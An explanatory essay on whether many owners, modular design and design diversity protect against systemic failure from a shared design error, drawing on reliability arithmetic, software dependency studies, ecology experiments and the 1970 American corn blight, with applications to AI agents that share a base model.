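# Do many different AI agents make a single design error less dangerous? Decentralisation, modularity and diversity as protection against systemic failure

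## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

A design error is a fault in how people specified, built or trained a system, and every copy of the system carries it. Systemic failure means that so many parts fail at once that the whole stops working. Farmers, engineers and bankers have long asked whether variety among the parts can keep a design error from growing into a systemic failure. The question now arises for artificial intelligence, where a few models serve a very large number of people. The hopeful answer is that many separate AIs are safer than one because a mistake in one will be absent from the rest, and some writers on AI safety propose relying on many AIs for that reason.

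Suppose a town has ten bakeries. If one chain owns them all, the town has many ovens but one owner controls them. If ten families own them, control is spread out, but the families may all buy flour from the same mill. One contaminated batch would then close every bakery on the same morning. The town would still have bread that day only if some bakeries used another mill.

In the claim that "many AIs are safer", "many" can refer to agents, owners or designs. Many agents means only that many copies are running. Many owners means that control is divided among many decision-makers, which is called decentralisation. Many designs means that systems with the same function are built differently, so that a fault in one is absent from the others, which is called design diversity. A population is a monoculture if all or most of its members share one design or one critical component, however many owners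 it has.

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a task. When agents share a flaw, its source is usually the base model, the trained model on which they run. Thousands of agents can run on the same base model. Alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers and users want it to pursue, depends heavily on training, so a flaw in a base model's alignment is likely to reach every agent that runs on it.

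The number of firms deploying agents does not determine how diverse the agents' designs are. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes different firms deploying agents with overlapping training data and similar base models, which may lead the agents to converge on the same strategies even though the firms never collaborate. A single developer, meanwhile, often maintains several families of models with different failure modes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on insurance for AI agents, counts this as a partial protection against correlated failure within one provider.

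*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a model to estimate how much less protection many agents provide when they share a design. A single agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover its recoverable losses at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 per agent, because bad outcomes rarely hit many of them at once. If all 256 share one base model, the figure still falls, but only to $782 per agent, about five times as much as for independent agents.

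### Ten systems, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error

Suppose that ten systems do the same work and each has a 1% chance of containing a fatal design error. If all ten share one design, there is a 99% chance that they all work and a 1% chance that they all fail. If ten teams produce ten designs whose errors are independent, a flaw in one design doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another. The probability that exactly k of the ten systems fail is then the number of ways to pick k systems out of ten, times 0.01 to the power k, times 0.99 to the power 10 − k.

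| Outcome | One shared design | Ten independent designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Two or more fail | 1% | 0.43% |
| Six or more fail | 1% | about 2 in 10 billion |
| All ten fail | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As the bottom row shows, diversity does not reduce the average number of failures. It replaces a rare total failure with more frequent partial ones. In nearly all of the cases that make up the 9.6%, exactly one system fails.

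Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If ten failures are ten times as bad as one, the two arrangements are equally good on average. Often ten failures are far worse. If one hospital out of ten closes, the other nine can take its patients, but if all ten close, nobody can. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is 1 unit with a shared design and 0.109 with independent ones, so diversity removes almost nine-tenths of it. If the overall system stops working only when six or more of the ten are down, diversity removes practically all of the expected harm.

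In the opposite case, a single failure is enough to cause the full harm. For example, ten laboratories store the same dangerous virus, each using a different containment design. One escape is enough to start an epidemic, so the top row is the relevant one, and using ten designs is almost ten times as dangerous as using one. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents if any one of them could do irreversible damage on its own.

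An obvious objection to the example is that ten designs cost more than one, so a budget that buys one design with a 1% error rate may buy ten worse ones. Suppose each of the ten has a 3% chance of a fatal error. The expected number of failures triples, and the chance of at least one rises to 26%. But the chance that six or more fail together is still only about 1.4 in 10 million. As long as the errors are independent, poorer quality makes small failures much more common but does little to weaken the protection against total failure.

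### Coupling, or whether the survivors survive

The example so far assumes that the systems without the error keep working. Suppose instead that ten power stations each run at 95% of capacity, and one trips because of a design error that the other nine do not share. The nine would each have to run at about 106% to carry its load, so they trip as well, and the whole region loses power. If each design has a 1% chance of such an error, ten independent designs give a 9.6% chance of a total blackout, compared with 1% for a single shared design.

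Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. The sociologist Charles Perrow made it a central term in the study of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of an analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) describes a tightly coupled system as one in which processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate the failure of one component from the others. In a loosely coupled system such as a university, a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and the administration can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

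Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that combine tight coupling with interactions too complex for anyone to foresee. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that both properties matter but reject his pessimism. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which does add complexity. For example, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. But designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting and controlling the handover of aircraft between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

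That arrangement is modular, meaning that its parts have many internal connections and few connections to each other. Modularity limits how far a failure spreads, but it doesn't protect against an error that every module already contains. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, uses a distinction from finance between contagion and common exposure. In contagion, distress starts in one place and spreads through the links between institutions. In common exposure, the same shock hits many institutions at once, so they can fail together even if they aren't linked. Loose coupling and modularity protect against contagion, while design diversity protects against common exposure. As the power stations show, diversity can be useless or even harmful where contagion is strong.

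Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only those at the top have a complete view. Systems with unexpected interactions need decentralised control, because only the operators close to a fault can make sense of it. A system with both problems needs both kinds of control, and Perrow saw no clear way to resolve this conflict short of massive redesign. Handing such a system to many owners may slow the response to a failure without removing any of the shared faults.

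### Errors that are partly shared

Real designs usually fall somewhere between identical and fully independent. Their builders read the same textbooks, buy the same parts and train their systems on the same data. Even programs that teams wrote independently have failed on the same inputs. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if the systems failed independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail through one shared cause.

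Nuclear engineering supplies a simple way to put a number on this. The beta-factor model splits the failure probability p of each component in two. A share β of it comes from causes that strike both components of a pair at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, from causes private to each. The probability that both fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where βp is the chance of the shared cause and the squared part is the chance that two private failures happen to coincide. With p = 1% and β = 10%, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or 0.108%. Two fully independent components would both fail with a probability of 0.01%. A dependence of only one-tenth has made the double failure about 11 times as likely, and more than nine-tenths of the total comes from the shared cause.

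The formula also implies that the shared cause becomes relatively more important as components improve. At p = 0.1%, with β still at 10%, a double failure is about 100 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent. Adding more components hardly helps, because it reduces only the private part of the failure probability, which was already negligible. At p = 1%, the probability that ten components all fail is still about 0.1%, compared with 10⁻²⁰ if they failed independently.

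The model is crude because its shared cause always disables every component in the group. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use the alpha-factor or the multiple Greek letter model. Those two models have separate parameters for causes that disable two, three or more components.

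A different measure gives the number of independent systems that a correlated group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of systems and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from how much the share of systems that fail varies from one occasion to the next. Each of the n systems fails with probability p and contributes a variance of p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n for the share. A group of m independent systems would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

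Ten systems with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent systems. A thousand count as just under 2, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. This limit is lowest when the systems are repeated runs of one model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts from the same language model on the same item were worth between one and two independent verdicts. For the model with the most correlated verdicts, going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

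Using models from different developers helps, though less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

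The effective number describes the spread of an average and can badly understate the risk of total failure. In the beta-factor example above, the correlation between any two components is about 0.1, so ten of them count as roughly five independent ones. Five independent components with a 1% failure rate would all fail together once in 10 billion cases, whereas the beta-factor model gives a one in a thousand chance that all ten fail together. The effective number is the right summary for a panel of judges that votes on many small questions, but the size of the shared cause matters more when assessing the risk of catastrophe.

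### Response diversity

Both β and ρ depend on the fault in question, so a group of systems has no single value of either. Bakeries that buy from ten different mills are independent with respect to bad flour, but a burst in their shared water main would stop all of them.

Ecologists call the variety that matters here response diversity, which *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability* (Kunze, Petchey and colleagues, 2025) describes as the difference among species in how they respond to a disturbance. Functional diversity, by contrast, concerns the roles that species play in an ecosystem. An effect trait, such as the rate at which a species takes up resources, determines what the species contributes, while a response trait, such as the highest temperature it tolerates, determines how it fares when conditions change. For one species to make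 up for the loss of another, the two need similar effect traits and different response traits. When every species that does a certain job reacts to a disturbance in the same way, resilience is low, as *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* points out, and adding more such species does not raise it. Likewise, ten AI models can differ in developer, price and writing style, but if the same input misleads all ten, those differences don't protect against it.

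*Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* (Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows the trade-off from the ten-system example in living plants. The researchers used field records to estimate how 96 plant species respond to more or less intensive land use. They then cut turf from 39 grassland plots, divided it into 156 pieces, moved the pieces to a common garden and changed how often they mowed and whether they fertilised. After two years, the pieces with high response diversity had kept their function steadier, as measured by the light the vegetation reflected, but they also tended to lose species without replacement. The plant community as a whole kept functioning because some species thrived under the conditions that eliminated others.

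This protection is limited when a sudden shock harms most species at once. Kunze and colleagues simulated 14,175 communities of ten species each, lowered the temperature from 22°C to 15°C for a while before restoring it, and compared the results with data from 134 real experiments. How well a community held up depended consistently on the average response of its species, while response diversity made a difference only in simulations where the species did not compete with each other. In the most stable communities, all the species resisted the shock strongly or recovered from it fast. Against a fault that hurts nearly every design, making each design sturdier helps more than making the designs more varied.

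## Modular design: the rewrite of Mozilla and an experiment on animal populations

Ten power stations on one grid can fail together because each failure overloads the rest. One remedy is to divide the system into parts that depend little on each other. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why this works, in a story about two watchmakers.

### Two watchmakers and a building full of cubicles

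*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers phoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

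Simon supposed that each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a 1% chance of an interruption. Each interruption loses Tempus the work of about 100 parts, and Hora the work of about five. The probability that Tempus finishes a watch he has started is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, ten larger and the watch itself), but each attempt has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of success.

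Simon estimated from this that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. That is roughly twice too high, because the estimate charges Hora five parts for every attempt, although nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. If p is the chance of an interruption at each step, the expected number of steps needed to complete an assembly of n parts is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus. Hora needs 10.6 steps per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

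This protection adds steps to Hora's work. If the phone never rings, Tempus needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110, because Hora also has to join the subassemblies together. According to the formula, Hora's method is faster only if interruptions come more often than about once in 5,000 steps.

Simon used the story to argue that complex things evolve faster when they have stable parts, which would explain why so many complex things have them. He also applied it to collapse. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the large territories he had built it from, but no further.

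The parts of real systems are seldom as separate as Hora's subassemblies. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run is affected only by their average temperature.

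The inner walls therefore delay the heat but don't stop it. Such a delay helps a lot against a spreading fault if someone notices the fault in time, but very little otherwise.

### How far a change can reach in Mozilla and Linux

One file in a computer program depends on another if it uses something defined there, such as a function. A change to the second file can break the first. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, mapped these dependencies in two large programs and calculated each program's propagation cost, the average share of its files that a change to one file can affect, directly or through other files.

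Suppose a program has four files, A, B, C and D, where B uses a function from A, C uses one from B, and D uses one from C. The dependency matrix has a row and a column for each file, with a 1 wherever the row's file directly uses the column's file, so this matrix contains three 1s. Multiplying the matrix by itself marks the pairs two steps apart, and multiplying by it once more marks the pairs three steps apart. Each file also counts as reaching itself in zero steps. The table combines these results and gives the number of steps from each file to the files it depends on.

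| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | | | |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | | |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| **D** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each column shows which files a change to one file can affect. A change to A can affect all four files, while a change to D affects only D. Ten of the 16 cells are filled, so the propagation cost is 10/16, or 62.5%. If a programmer rewrites C so that it no longer depends on B, the program splits into two modules, A with B and C with D. Only six cells are then filled, and the propagation cost drops to 37.5%.

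MacCormack and colleagues compared the operating system Linux, which a scattered community of volunteers had developed, with the web browser Mozilla, which began as a product of one company, Netscape. In the first public version of Mozilla, from 1998, a change to one file could affect about 17% of the files on average. In a version of Linux of similar size, the figure was about 5%. Later in 1998, developers redesigned Mozilla to make it more modular, and Mozilla's figure fell below 3%.

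The comparison with Linux is weak evidence about the effect of decentralised development, since the two programs do different jobs. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, found evidence that products mirror the structure of the organisations that make them. But a deliberate redesign made Mozilla more modular than Linux within months, so a program doesn't need scattered developers to be modular.

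Propagation cost counts the files that a change could reach, but most changes break nothing. The study did not measure whether the redesigned browser failed less often. An experiment with small soil animals gives more useful evidence that modules limit actual damage.

### Springtails in linked habitats

In *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact*, Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) kept populations of the springtail *Folsomia candida*, a tiny soil arthropod, in networks of small habitats, or patches, linked so that the animals could move between them. The networks were modular, meaning that most links joined patches in the same group. Once the populations had settled, the researchers removed animals from one patch and tracked the effects on the others. Such a loss can spread because fewer animals move from the depleted patch to its neighbours, while the neighbours'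 own animals continue to leave.

Ecologists measure how modular a network is with a formula that Gilarranz (2020), in *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks*, also uses. Each module contributes

l/L − (d/2L)²

where l is the number of links inside the module, L is the number of links in the whole network, and d is the total number of link ends at the module's patches. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the module. The second is the share that would lie there if the links ran at random. Suppose that eight patches form two groups of four, with every patch linked to the other three in its group and a single link joining the groups. There are 13 links, six of them inside each group, and each group has 13 link ends. Each group contributes 6/13 − (13/26)², or about 0.21, so the network's modularity is about 0.42. A network in which every patch is linked to every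 other has a modularity of 0.

Distance alone might protect a patch far from the damage. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an early report on the experiment, therefore compared patches that were the same number of links from the depleted one. In counts made with cameras and image-recognition software, patches in the same module as the depleted patch held fewer animals than equally distant patches in other modules, so the boundary itself gave some protection. In the 2017 results, highly modular networks contained the damage within the module where it began.

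The researchers then simulated the populations to find out what drawbacks modularity has. Without any disturbance, the more modular networks supported smaller total populations, because animals had fewer routes to places with room for them. With even a small local disturbance, the more modular networks supported larger populations than the less modular ones. *The Importance of Being Modular* (Sales-Pardo, 2017), a commentary on the study, notes that this advantage also persisted under strong disturbances.

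The evidence for the benefit is stronger than that for the cost, because the researchers observed the containment in living animals, whereas the cost comes from the model. In the 2014 report, they had compared networks of equal size with different degrees of modularity and found no trend in the number of animals. Still, Simon's story gives reason to expect such a cost, since Hora's extra 110 steps are wasted when the phone doesn't ring.

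### A component that every module uses

Simon noticed an exception to near-decomposability in his own main example from economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. A component like this connects modules that are otherwise largely separate.

Suppose that B, C and D in the four-file program each use A directly and do not use each other. The program still has three dependencies, but its propagation cost is 7/16, or 44%, instead of 62.5%. Because propagation cost is an average, the measure improves even though a fault in A still reaches every file.

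Modern software has many such components, because programmers build on packages that others have published. Each package is a separate module, usually with its own owner, and the owners rarely coordinate. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) measured how security flaws spread through npm, the main public collection of packages for the programming language JavaScript. They randomly sampled 1,077,946 packages and traced every package that each one needs, directly or through other packages.

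Known flaws in 1,083 packages left 232,836 packages, or 21.6% of the sample, with at least one flaw among their dependencies. Among packages that have dependencies, the share was 35%. Seven flaws accounted for a quarter of all the cases, and 23 accounted for half. Not every case is dangerous, since a program may never run the flawed part of a package it includes. But dividing npm among a huge number of owners did not prevent a few flaws from reaching a large share of it.

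Programmers often don't choose these shared components themselves. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects in each of ten package collections and counted the indirect dependencies that came with each one the developers had declared. The average was 24.7 in Maven, which serves Java, and 4.3 in npm. The average Maven project declared about five packages and received another 75 with them.

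CocoaPods, a collection of packages for Apple devices, had the lowest average, at 0.3. Arafat attributes this to the fact that apps for these devices get most of their functions from Apple's own system software, so they have few packages in common. The apps are less isolated than the average suggests, because a fault in that software could reach every one of them. A count of packages would miss this software, even though it is the most widely shared component.

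### Faults that travel and faults that are already everywhere

All of this evidence concerns faults that start in one place and spread. Boundaries between modules don't protect against a design error that every module already contains, because the error doesn't need to spread. If Hora uses the same flawed ten-part subassembly throughout a watch, every subassembly has the flaw, despite the boundaries between them. Likewise, if the springtails' laboratory overheats, every module gets hot, however few links there are between them.

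Propagation cost can even improve as such a fault becomes more widespread. Suppose the programmers of the four-file program remove its dependencies by pasting a copy of the same function into each file. Each file now reaches only itself, and the propagation cost falls to 4/16, or 25%, the lowest possible value for four files. But any error in the original function is now in all four files.

A travelling fault can be detected early because it has to pass through the few parts that connect one module to the next. Gilarranz (2020) calls these bridging patches sentinel nodes, because a disease or an invasive species that enters a new module reaches them before the rest of that module. In one simulated landscape, 22 of the 100 patches were sentinels, so an ecologist could get early warning of a spreading disturbance by watching only those. There is no such warning for a fault that is already everywhere,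 because it appears wherever the conditions that trigger it occur, which may be in every module on the same day.

Dividing AI agents into teams that rarely exchange messages would slow the spread of a false belief or a malicious instruction, but it would not protect against a flaw in the base model they share.

Many software faults first spread through connections and then persist as separate copies. A flaw in an npm package spreads through dependencies when developers install it, but each installation leaves a copy on the developer's own machine. Cutting the connection to npm afterwards would not remove those copies.

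### Repairs use the same links

Isolation also prevents animals from healthy patches from resettling an empty one. The 2014 springtail report calls connectivity a "two-edged sword", since a disturbance spreads along the same routes that benefit the population in normal times.

*Spread of networked populations is determined by the interplay between dispersal behavior* (2023), a later study of the same species, found that algebraic connectivity predicted how populations spread, both in a model and in real networks. When something diffuses along the links of a network, as heat does through Simon's building, algebraic connectivity is the rate at which the most persistent difference between the patches fades. For the network of two groups of four patches joined by one link, this rate is about 0.35. Differences within a group fade at a rate of at least 4, or about 11 times as fast. The single link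 slows the spread of both damage and recovery between the groups.

Software developers face the same trade-off when they decide whether to accept new versions of the packages they use. Many package collections, including npm, rely on a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency. A project with a lock file is safe from a faulty new release until its developers choose to update, but it also keeps any faults in the old versions, even after newer releases have fixed them.

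Slow adoption of fixes seems to be a large part of the problem in npm. Robinson and colleagues found that a fix became available a median of four years and 11 months after the first flawed version was released. Most of that time passed before the public knew of the flaw, and in 83% of cases the fix came out before the flaw was announced. Only about 7% of the flaws had no fix. Yet more than a fifth of the packages still depended on a flawed version, even though the researchers looked only at each package's default or latest stable release.

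One reason is that a fix often arrives as part of a major new version, which may be incompatible with the programs that use the package. Each owner then has to decide whether the update is worth the trouble. A single owner could repair all the copies at once, but could also break them all.

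## Many seed companies, one shared trait: the American corn blight of 1970

By 1970 more than a hundred American companies sold hybrid corn seed, but most of the country's corn carried the same trait, which made the seed cheaper to produce. That summer a fungus that was especially destructive to plants with this trait spread across the eastern half of the country, and the harvest fell about 15% short.

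### A cheaper way to make hybrid seed

A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers on its ears. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side and lets pollen from one fertilise the ears of the other. The plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves, so workers used to pull off their tassels by hand every summer. The Harvard Crimson's *New Hybrid Slashes Cost of Seed Corn* (1950) called this the most expensive part of the business. Jones and Mangelsdorf described a way to avoid it in *The Production of Hybrid Corn Seed Without Detasseling*.

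Their method relies on plants that make no working pollen. This sterility comes from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which a corn plant inherits from its mother. Breeders found the most useful type, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm (T-cytoplasm), in a Texas variety. A crop without pollen would set no grain. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Effects* explains that breeders solved this problem by pollinating a sterile mother line with a father line that has a "restorer" gene in its nucleus. The seed inherits T-cytoplasm from the mother and the restorer gene from the father, and the gene overrides the sterility. The farmer's plants then shed pollen normally, but they all have T-cytoplasm.

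A company that kept pulling tassels by hand had higher costs than its rivals, and nobody in the trade knew of a drawback to the new method. Breeders also knew of another sterile type, S-cytoplasm, but according to *LBN Cytoplasm*, a later patent, it did not keep plants reliably sterile across a wide range of inbred lines. A judge's order, *Research Corp. v. Pfister Associated Growers, Inc* (Robson, 1969), shows that by 1969 the owner of a patent on hybrid seed production was suing Pioneer, DeKalb and other competing firms. No authority told these companies to use one design, yet Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had T-cytoplasm.

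### How the trait made plants susceptible

Southern corn leaf blight was an old, minor disease in the United States. The familiar form of the fungus, race O, normally attacks only leaves, whereas race T also attacks stalks, husks, ears and cobs, according to Crop Protection Network's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight of Corn* (2019). *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, a study of the fungus's DNA, distinguishes the two by a poison, T-toxin, that only race T makes.

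The toxin works on T-cytoplasm because of a single gene in the mitochondria, the parts of the cytoplasm that supply the cell with energy. The gene arose when pieces of two other genes joined together. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* describes its product, a protein in the inner membrane of the mitochondria that makes plants both male-sterile and sensitive to the toxin. The toxin binds to this protein and makes the membrane leak, which cuts off the cell's energy. Breeders could not easily remove the sensitivity and keep the sterility, because the same protein caused both.

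*Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a chapter reprinted from the 1985 book *Altered Harvest*, recounts that two plant breeders in the Philippines had seen the fungus ravage hybrids with T-cytoplasm as early as 1957 and reported it in 1962 and 1965. Donald Duvick of Pioneer, the largest seed company, replied that nobody had noted such a difference in the United States and suggested that Philippine conditions had weakened the plants.

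In Illinois in 1963, the plant pathologist A. L. Hooker and colleagues took the inbred lines that had failed in the Philippines, grew them with normal cytoplasm and with T-cytoplasm, and exposed them to the fungus. They found no difference and did not publish the result. The comparison was sound, but the fungus they used was not race T. A test can miss a weakness shared by every copy of a design if it doesn't include the condition that triggers it.

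The US Secretary of Agriculture told President Nixon that the disease's new strength came from an unforeseen mutation. Later evidence makes the outbreak look less like a freak event. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found the genes for T-toxin in ancestral species of the fungus, which suggests the genes are ancient. A second fungus that specifically attacked corn with T-cytoplasm appeared at about the same time. Such corn grew on tens of millions of acres, so any fungus that could exploit it had an enormous supply of food.

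### From Florida to Ontario

Race T turned up in scattered Midwestern fields in 1969. The first report of 1970 came from southern Florida in February, and by 18 June the disease covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi. The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days in warm, wet weather, and the wind carried its spores north. By late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

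The fungus reached the Corn Belt, the Midwestern region that grows most American corn, months after the first report from Florida. The delay was of little use to farmers there, because they had planted vulnerable seed before they knew of the danger.

The size of the loss is uncertain. On 1 July the government forecast an average yield of 83.1 bushels per acre, but farmers harvested 71.7, about 14% less. Bauer attributes part of the shortfall to drought. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss from the disease at 15% of the crop and $1 billion, equivalent to at least $6 billion in 2015. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024), a scientific review, gives about 16% and $8 billion in today's money. Other estimates range from 10% in TIME's *The Farm Plague* to 25% in Shike's *When the Corn Died*. Some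 southern states lost more than half their corn, while dry weather protected much of the western Corn Belt.

### The reserve of normal seed

By late summer plant pathologists had identified the cause and a likely remedy, according to the American Phytopathological Society. Companies could go back to seed with normal cytoplasm and pull the tassels by hand. They still had such seed, partly because the sterile method depends on it. A line without pollen cannot reproduce alone, so breeders must keep a fertile version of it, with normal cytoplasm, to pollinate it. Farmers also buy new hybrid seed every spring, so a bad design can disappear from the fields much faster than from an orchard.

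Even so, the companies had far too little normal seed for 1971. They grew extra over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by spring they had enough for only about 23% of the crop, Doyle reports. Much of it went to southern states to form a barrier against the fungus. Companies sold susceptible seed in cooler and drier states, and gave many Midwestern farmers a mixture of normal and susceptible seed. Some farmers paid two or three times the market price for resistant seed on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload.

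TIME warned that the blight could destroy half of the 1971 crop if the weather favoured it. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back. About 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage still had slight or mild infection, but the country's yields were the highest on record. Bauer considers the weather more important than the resistant seed. There was not enough resistant seed for everyone until 1972, so replacing the faulty design from the reserve took two years, and good weather limited the damage in 1971.

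Without fertile versions of their commercial lines, breeders would have had to rebuild them. They could have taken an old variety with normal cytoplasm as the mother, pollinated it with a commercial line, and then pollinated the offspring with the same line again and again. The first cross leaves half of the old variety's nuclear genes, and each later cross halves the remainder. After n later crosses the average share is

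(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

so six of them bring it below 1%. That makes seven generations, or at least three years even with two crops a year, before companies could start to multiply the seed for sale. Each harvest in the meantime would have depended on the weather.

The American chestnut had no such reserve. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) reports that a fungus virtually destroyed it because the whole species was highly susceptible, despite its genetic variation. It adds that replacement crop varieties are often ready in industrialised countries but may not be in poorer ones, where breeding programmes are small or absent.

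Most Americans hardly noticed the blight, because the United States had surplus corn from earlier years and livestock farmers could feed their animals other grains. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle cites, argued that a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

### Why competition and variety did not help

In the Supreme Court of Iowa case *Lucas v. Pioneer, Inc* (1977), 19 farmers sued 116 seed producers over seed for the 1970 season, alleging that the companies knew, or should have known, that the seed was highly susceptible to disease. The court ruled on whether the farmers could sue as a group, so it did not settle who was to blame. But the list of defendants indicates how many separate businesses produced seed.

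One measure of variety is the effective number of types, which is 1 divided by the probability that two plants picked at random are of the same type. If 116 companies had equal shares of the market, the effective number of companies would be 116. If 87.5% of plants have T-cytoplasm and the rest have normal cytoplasm, two random plants match with probability 0.875² + 0.125², or about 0.78, so the effective number of cytoplasms, which was the relevant number for race T, is 1.28.

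The National Academy of Sciences investigated the epidemic, and the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) concluded that American corn plants had become, in one sense, "as alike as identical twins". It also reported that six inbred lines accounted for 71% of the corn area in 1969. By the time Doyle wrote, six lines accounted for 43%. This decline reduced the risk from many possible diseases, but twice as many inbred lines in 1970 would not have stopped race T if breeders had put T-cytoplasm into all of them. Counting brands can mislead in the same way when companies depend on one software supplier or when AI models from different developers share a weakness.

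Competition encouraged the uniformity because each company gained from cheaper production, while farmers bore most of the loss when the trait failed. But because there were many companies, one could act differently. The Funk Brothers Seed Company in Illinois noticed in 1968 that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and some milder strains of blight, and switched back to an older kind of hybrid. When its competitors were short of resistant seed, it had some to sell and raised its prices by 17%. Such a reward can keep an alternative on the market, though one company could not supply the whole country.

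Separate owners may also be slow to abandon a design that has failed elsewhere. South African breeders withdrew T-cytoplasm after an outbreak there in 1974, four years after the American epidemic, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

### Higher yields against a rare loss

Uniform hybrids had large benefits. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (Duvick 1984) reports that the productivity of American corn rose by an average of 3% a year for 50 years, more than quadrupling. The National Research Council attributes about half of the yield gains in major American crops to better varieties. Losing 15% of one harvest is small by comparison. The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) quotes a commenter who showed an audience about 70 years of changes in American corn yields, with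 the dates removed, and asked them to find the blight year, which nobody could do. The blogger, who blames genetic uniformity for the epidemic, tried the exercise and agreed that 1970 does not look extraordinary.

This is a strong defence of hybrid corn but a weaker one of T-cytoplasm, because companies could make hybrids without it. The trait's main benefit was cheaper seed, although North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that the hand-detasselled replacements performed less well.

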